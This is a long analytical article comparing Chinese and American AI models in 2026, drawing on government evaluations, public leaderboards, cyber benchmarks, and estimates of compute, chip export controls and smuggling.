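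PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified both test software engineering, but developers have had access to the SWE-Bench tasks for years. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 points on PortBench. This difference would be expected if DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public benchmark.

GPT-5.4 mini's results make this explanation less convincing. This cheap American model scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, a drop of 32 points, compared with 30 for V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 dropped 19 points and GPT-5.5 only 3. So the weaker American models also scored much lower on PortBench, as V4 Pro did. All the developers may have tuned their models to SWE-Bench, or PortBench may simply be hard enough to separate models that score similarly on an easier test.

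The gap also appears on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as whether the test is secret. V4 Pro did well on tasks that require reasoning to one short answer, and badly on those that involve many dependent steps or an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, might produce this pattern, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

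The two-month figure is probably closer to what people will experience when they use a model for help with mathematics, but CAISI's eight-month figure is the better guide for anyone who wants a model to take over a programming project.

### GLM-5.2 and a different set of tests

CAISI's next assessment gave a shorter lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed its overall capabilities near those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That is a six-month lag, in line with Epoch's figures for the year.

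The apparent gain of two months since V4 Pro is unreliable, because some of it may come from a change of tests. Before scoring GLM-5.2, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, from the overall score, which was then based on 15 benchmarks. On the tests that both models took, the only sizeable improvement was in the security challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%. GLM-5.2 was less than 2 points better on SWE-Bench Verified and about 1 point better on both science benchmarks, all within the margins of error. On PortBench it scored 41.7%, below V4 Pro's 43.8%.

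Z.ai had made a bolder claim about programming, that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but the test results didn't support Z.ai's ranking. Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on PortBench, 19 percentage points more than GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Opus 4.8 also led GLM-5.2 on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, by 87.1% to 75.3%. In mathematics the models were again almost equal, and GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the Stanford problems.

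### A shorter lag in cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the institute published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

The first kind consisted of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest level suits someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest requires a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

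| Tester | Chinese model | Type of test | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long attack. It fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was released.

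UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of the open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag had therefore shortened, though the institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through lacks the security knowledge for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Losing track of a long plan would be a general weakness of the kind that PortBench also seems to expose.

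GLM-5.2 was still far less capable than the best American models. It matched an American model from February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI warned that its four-month result did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

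### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 was the first test of that. UK AISI and CAISI evaluated it jointly in July, before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the same simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11. They called the results preliminary because the way K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark. They did not estimate the lag in months.

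Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and it came much closer to the April models on ExploitBench. Z.ai's own score for the model was 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen at Reuters. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

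Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench and published its results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, or 52%, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3, at 57.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored well below it, at 40.7%. So on this benchmark GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the frontier, as GLM-5.2 had been on UK AISI's separate tasks, even though the frontier had advanced sharply in the meantime. The comparison is rough because the testers used different set-ups.

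It also rests on public tasks. The Japanese institute pointed out that the flaws in ExploitBench are already known, and that GLM-5.3's training data may have included published analyses of them. The private security firm Irregular ran a different test with 13 multi-stage scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had never seen an open model do better, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

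In December 2026, the newest Chinese model in NIST's list of publications by the centre (called CAISSI in the latest ones) was GLM-5.3. The list had no assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro or MiniMax's M4.

### Objections to the tests

CAISI is awkwardly placed to judge Chinese models because it is part of the US Commerce Department and one of its tasks is to help keep America ahead. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It adds that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows the gap widening, while the index from the private company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady.

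CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. This is a good safeguard but an incomplete one, because CAISI knew from its 2025 tests that DeepSeek was weakest in software engineering and cybersecurity. A tester who wanted to show a long lag could have chosen more benchmarks from those domains from the start. There are also good reasons to include them, since programming is a major use of these models and governments worry most about security.

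CAISI's later results are better evidence that it isn't simply marking Chinese models down. It found that GLM-5.2 lags by four months in cyber capabilities, the same as the British figure for separate tasks. Britain is a close American ally and not a neutral party, but it has less at stake in the reputation of American companies. CAISI also published an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 of about 9.8 out of 16, higher than the 8.70 that Z.ai claimed for its own model. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because CAISI took the best of three attempts, which raises a score. But a tester trying to make Z.ai look bad would be unlikely to choose that method.

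CAISI's use of unpublished tests raises a different problem. Outsiders can't tell whether PortBench's hidden checks are correct or whether its tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI has promised a fuller description, but some secrecy is unavoidable because developers could train on published tasks, which would defeat the test's purpose. Readers who distrust PortBench can look at the public security benchmarks, where V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were also far behind.

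The best-supported objection is that testers may underestimate what open-weight models can do. A model's score depends on the instructions it receives, the software around it and how long it is allowed to work. AISI says it made no special effort to tune its set-up for the open models and probably underestimates them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so it used the prompt.

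When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled whether the software turned on the model's reasoning mode and passed its earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. Because they changed all three at once, they can't say which one mattered.

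A score of 0.61 was so odd that it prompted an investigation. GLM-5.2's first score of 2.80 looked plausible, but it also rose to 3.37 with the new settings. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed in any of these evaluations. CAISI seems to have avoided this one. It reports preserving the models' internal reasoning, as the developers advise, and its score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 is almost the same as the corrected Japanese score of 21.0%.

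Two other testing choices favour the American models. CAISI tested several of them with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. The public gets versions that block some requests, so for them the practical gap in cybersecurity is smaller than the gap in scores. Testers also give each model the same number of tokens, although tokens from Chinese models are often much cheaper. At list prices, one full-length run of the British simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus 4.5 run, testers could have run V4 Pro about 70 times, which would help with any task where success is easy to check.

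## Public leaderboards and the dispute over Kimi K3

Government testers need weeks to assess a model, so the first judgements usually come from public leaderboards. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model came third on one leaderboard and first on another, and some commentators declared that the American lead was over. In the same week, one analyst calculated lags behind the US frontier ranging from about six weeks to six months for K3.

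### Artificial Analysis: a weighted average

Artificial Analysis runs each model through nine benchmarks and takes a weighted average, with a maximum of 100. The company chooses both the benchmarks and the weights. K3's third place was on version 4.1 of the index, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) set these weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, such as reports and spreadsheets | 20% |
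| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs at the command line | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service for a bank | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall (8%) and avoiding false answers (4%) | 12% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA | Science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% |

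The index's weights can determine whether a change in a model counts as progress. K3 answered 46% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, up from 33% for Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance, rose from 39% to 51%. Under the weights above, the two changes together added about half a point to K3's index score. With equal weights for accuracy and hallucination, they would have almost cancelled out.

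Some of the tasks have no single right answer. In GDPval-AA, AI judges pick the better of two models' finished work, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. It gave K3 a rating of 1668, against 1600 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 1760 for Fable 5. In the latest version of a similar test, AA-Briefcase, every judge is a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. That could favour American models, although K3 came second on AA-Briefcase in July.

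Artificial Analysis considers its index the most useful single comparison of language models. The analyst scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability, because agent work and fairly short programming tasks made up 58% of version 4.1. That seems right. The index is a reasonable guide for a company choosing a model for office work, but a model could score well on it and still be weak at advanced mathematics.

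### Arena: votes between two answers

On Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena calculates ratings from all the votes, on the same kind of scale as chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If two models have equal ratings, each should win half of their contests. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of them, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%. So the top-ranked model may lose to the runner-up nearly half the time.

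Arena voters reward what they can see in a minute or two, such as a clear explanation or an attractive layout. Few will check a long proof or look for a security hole in a program. Their votes are therefore better evidence of how well a model builds web pages, where appearance matters a lot, than of how well it does science or mathematics.

Arena ranks models separately for different kinds of request, and K3 came first in front-end coding, in which models build web pages. On the broader text leaderboard, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June. Fortune (2026) described K3 as the best model available according to an Arena benchmark, which makes a result about building web pages sound like a judgment of the model overall.

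### The claim that the lead had gone

K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, and just ahead of Opus 4.8 with 56. It was cheap for a model at that level, averaging $0.94 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. A week later Anthropic released Opus 5, which took the lead with 61, and K3 fell to fourth with its score unchanged, as Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) shows.

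Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", citing K3's Arena results and price. But the article also described K3 as having caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago", which is still a short lag. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic were working on newer systems that could restore some of the US lead.

Moonshot's own results support the claim less strongly than the headline suggests. The company published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks that it had picked itself. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5, the best public American model, on only 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, few tested serious mathematics, and none tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long texts.

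Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, took a middle position in the newsletter Interconnects. He put the gap at "say 3-5 months", down from the six to nine months previously under debate. K3 was the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Lambert thought R1 did well because DeepSeek was unusually quick to adopt reasoning, then a new method, whereas Moonshot had improved its data, algorithms and model design all at once, as the American companies do. If he is right, K3 is less likely to be a one-off.

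Other prominent people also gave estimates without a calculation. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that the US lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. His estimate of two to three years looks too high, because the longest lag in Epoch AI's data, which begin in 2023, is 14 months.

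### Six weeks behind or five months

scaling01 did show the working. The method was to find the American models just below and just above K3 on each index and count the time since their release.

| | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's score | 57 | 155.5 |
| American model just below | Opus 4.8 (late May) | GPT-5.3 Codex (February) |
| American model just above | Fable 5 (June) | GPT-5.4 Pro (March) |
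| Backward-looking lag | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag from fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored about a quarter of the way from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and scaling01's central estimate of the lag was 1.5 months. On the ECI, Epoch AI's combined capability score, K3 scored much closer to GPT-5.3 Codex than to GPT-5.4 Pro, and scaling01's central estimate was 5.3 months.

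Mathematics explains part of the difference between the two lags. K3 did badly on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard problems, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. FrontierMath counts towards the ECI but not the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 also fitted a curve relating the two indexes across many models. For K3's Artificial Analysis score of 57, the curve predicts an ECI of about 158, which is 2.8 points above K3's actual ECI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that shortfall is 2.4 months of progress, more than half of the difference between the lags. The uncertainty is large enough that it could be chance, but the FrontierMath result makes a real weakness more likely.

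The measured gap also depends on how hard the tests are. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 scored 85% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* and The Decoder. Both models could do most of the tasks, so there was little room for a gap. On version 4.0, which has harder tasks, K3 scored 12.6%, while Artificial Analysis gives GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9%. A weighted average that includes the easier version will make K3 look almost level. The ECI adjusts for difficulty, so a 4-point gap on a test that both models have nearly mastered can count for as much as a wider gap elsewhere.

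The third cause is that these rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not use, as the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) noted. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 100 days before K3. If Mythos Preview would have matched Fable 5's score of 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, American developers had passed K3's level by early April, and the lag was at least 3.3 months, twice scaling01's estimate. The assumption is reasonable because scaling01 puts Mythos Preview and Fable 5 within about a point of each other on the ECI. Including Mythos Preview would not change K3's ECI lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro was already ahead of K3 in March.

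The five-month estimate is the better one for general capability. It has also held up, since K3 still ranked between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch's September scores. Someone who uses a model mainly to make web pages or do routine office work would notice a much smaller gap.

scaling01's forward-looking lags to Mythos Preview, 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, count from April to late December 2026. Counting from K3's launch, the wait would be a little over five months.

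The choice of index matters even more for long-range forecasts. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, but never would if the ECI trends continued. One explanation scaling01 offers is that developers can see which skills the Artificial Analysis index rewards, and those skills are easy to improve with practice and automatic marking. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fits this explanation. Three months after K3, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, up from the 12.6% that Artificial Analysis had measured for K3. Different testers produced the two scores, but a rise that large must be mostly real. Still, the test covers command-line work, and the rise need not mean a similar gain in other skills.

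### Why a percentage gap is not a lag

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, measured a gap of 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The "around 3 percent" that the press reported in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, also came from Bloomberg Intelligence.

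The time lag implied by a percentage gap between two scores on the same day depends on how fast the leader's score was rising. A 3% gap is three months of progress if the best American score rises by 1% a month, but two weeks if it rises by 6% a month.

On some scales, a percentage lead has no meaning. Suppose the best American model has an Arena rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese model has one of 1,460. The American model is 2.7% ahead and should win 56% of the votes between them. Arena's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change none of its predictions, but it would reduce the percentage lead to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.7%.

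Even where zero does mean that a model failed every task, the percentage gap depends on how hard the tasks are. K3 was 4% behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 68% behind on version 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol came out one week before K3, and that interval is the same whichever test is used.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figures probably show that Chinese models improved faster than American ones on the tests it used. But the gap was much wider on the Artificial Analysis index that same autumn. In September the index's top six models, with scores from 47 to 53, were all American, so the best Chinese model was at least 6 points, or 11%, behind the leader.

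### The rankings in December 2026

Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, usually to make it harder, and the same models' scores moved up and down as a result.

| When | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, before version 4.1 | 65 | not yet released | not yet released |
| July, version 4.1 | 60 | 61 | not yet released |
| 1 September, before version 4.3 | 62 | 63 | 66 |
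| September, version 4.3 | 50 | 51 | 53 |

Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 in September, although the model had not got worse. Comparing that 53 with K3's 57 from July would wrongly suggest that K3 was ahead, when it was well behind. For this reason, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, stores scores from different versions of the leaderboard separately. Raschka (2026) recorded scores from version 4.3.2 on 24 October and the first ones from version 5.0 on 1 November. Version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

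Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived just before the change. On 26 October it was in fourth place with 55 points, 3 behind the best American model, according to the South Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. The date suggests that this score came from version 4.3.2. DeepSeek ranked higher on Artificial Analysis's separate cybersecurity index, where an October version of V4.1 Flash came second overall, completing 57% of tasks.

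Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives K3.1 Pro a score of 46 on version 5, one point lower than when MiniMax launched M4. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, after the change of version, and it scored 65. So K3.1 Pro is 19 points behind on version 5. Comparing its October score of 55 with Fable 5.2's 65 would give a misleading gap of 10 points, because the two scores come from different sets of tests.

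Most of the increase in the gap from 3 points to 19 seems to come from better American models rather than the new tests. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1, Anthropic's early September model, at 50, apparently also on version 5. That would put K3.1 Pro 4 points behind it. Fable 5.2 then raised Anthropic's score by 15 points in under three months.

The same scores allow a rough estimate of the lag in December. The highest-scoring Chinese model, M4, had 47 points, below the 50 of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic launched on about 1 September. By early December the lag on this index was therefore more than three months, at least double scaling01's estimate for K3 in July. It may have been longer, since older American models could also score above 47 on version 5.

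At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) gave a larger number in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, warning that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". This was a forecast, not a test result. A day earlier, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) had reported that Z.ai had not yet released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

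Delays of that kind could produce a nine-month lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model is as close to the frontier at launch as the last one was. The lag then grows until the next launch, so its average is three months longer than on launch day if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and six months longer if it releases one every twelve. Slowing from the first schedule to the second would raise an average lag of six months to nine. China's overall lag would grow by less if Alibaba, DeepSeek or MiniMax released something better in the meantime, but a shortage of computing power could delay all of them at once.

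## Chips, distillation and unreleased models

Chinese developers have stayed about six or seven months behind the American frontier despite having far less computing power. Efficient training, copying and a supply of foreign chips help explain how, and each of these advantages could weaken. The published estimate of the lag leaves out models that companies in both countries have built but not released.

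### How much compute each country has

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100, which Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, began shipping in 2022. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and puts China's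 total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

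A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and got almost the same total. Their agreement is reassuring, but both analysts had to guess a lot.

OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, equal to over 60% of ChinaTalk's total for China. Google DeepMind used 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). China's compute is split among many developers and all other AI uses in the country, so Moonshot and DeepSeek must each have only a small part of it.

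### How the export controls work

The US Department of Commerce requires a licence to export chips above certain performance limits to China. Its first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing only the data exchange. The resulting H800 was as fast at arithmetic as the H100, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them before Commerce extended the rules to cover it a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip but plenty of memory bandwidth. That made it poor for training models but good for serving them to users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted them too, in April 2025.

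In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its rules on chip exports to China. Officials had previously refused almost every application to sell China the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required them to judge applications case by case. An exporter has to show that its sales to China won't delay American orders, and may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export.

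In July a US Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

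Beijing was still limiting imports overall, to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. But at roughly $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips, so either the buyers had not yet paid for most of the stock or the reported number was too high.

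The latest American rule concerns chips outside China. Since 2023 a Chinese company has needed a licence to buy advanced chips even for a subsidiary abroad (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But it could still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales to such data centres and told their operators to check who owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

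This rule could matter more than the dispute over H200s, because rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate. Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because the data centres are far away and the connection is slow. During training, chips exchange data mainly with other chips in the same building, so their distance from the engineers hardly matters. Moonshot has also warned that losing foreign computing power could double the time between its major releases, which suggests that it relies on rented chips for development.

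### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Epoch estimated this number in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Reporters also found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. After allowing for false allegations and undetected cases, Epoch put the total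 at about 530,000.

Epoch's other method relied on dealers in China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers will talk to journalists. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000 chips. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about hidden activity. For example, Epoch assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diversion.

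Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though trade statistics often disagree for more ordinary reasons.

### Huawei's output

China's main alternative to foreign chips is Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of these chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They will add about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, almost as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's earlier count combined. But Nvidia will add about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei will add less than 4% as much.

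Huawei's newest chip has roughly half the arithmetic speed of a 2022 H100. American restrictions on chipmaking machines keep its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, from packing in as many transistors as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan can. The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Huawei is putting slower memory in half of its chips and using up a stock of foreign memory in about 430,000 others. Once that stock is gone, Huawei will need Chinese-made or smuggled memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made memory.

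The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but still projects that its output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's is growing faster. China's compute could therefore double in a year and still become a smaller share of the world's.

Chinese chips also have buggier and worse-documented software than Nvidia's, so Chinese developers will probably keep training on Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

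China's compute gap with the United States therefore depends heavily on which chip exports Washington allows. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. If Washington approved the B30A, a more advanced chip that Nvidia designed for China, the ratio would fall below four to one. The January rule doesn't cover the B30A, because it applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States.

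### What a shortage of chips prevents

Developers need chips for experiments as well as for final training runs. Researchers can't know in advance which data mix or design change will work, so they train many smaller models to find out. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments and other research rather than to the final runs of the models it released. A company with a tenth of the chips might still have enough for one big run but would test far fewer ideas before it.

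Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that, on a visit to Moonshot, he shocked the Kimi researchers by joking that a researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100s to work with. He added that Chinese companies have had fewer users to serve, so they could put more of their chips into training. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users.

That advantage shrinks when a model becomes popular. After launching K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting customers' demands took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI devoted an enormous amount to next-generation research.

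### What Moonshot's efficiency gain can offset

Moonshot says a given amount of compute improved Kimi K3 as much as about 2.5 times that amount improved Kimi K2. It credits design changes, better data and better training methods, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

One change is to attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every new token with all the previous ones, which takes a lot of compute when the text is long. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers instead keep a fixed-size memory and update it as the model processes the text. Another change lets each layer of the model draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature needed 20% less training compute to match an ordinary one. K3 also has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 for each token.

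With a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency, 100,000 chips can do the training work of 250,000. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that pace it grows 2.5-fold in just under eight months. So if Moonshot alone had made such a gain, the gain would have offset about eight months of OpenAI's growth in compute.

But American companies become more efficient too. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Moonshot launched K2 in July 2025, a year before K3, so a 2.5-fold gain between the two models is about the normal pace. That gain probably helped Moonshot keep up, but it is poor evidence that the company was closing the gap.

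Moonshot also publishes many of its methods, so a competitor with more chips can use them too. In Interconnects, Lambert traced K3's attention design to methods that academics had published by late 2024. Even with more efficient training, a company still needs enough chips to serve a sudden rush of users, although the new attention design reduces the computing needed to process long texts.

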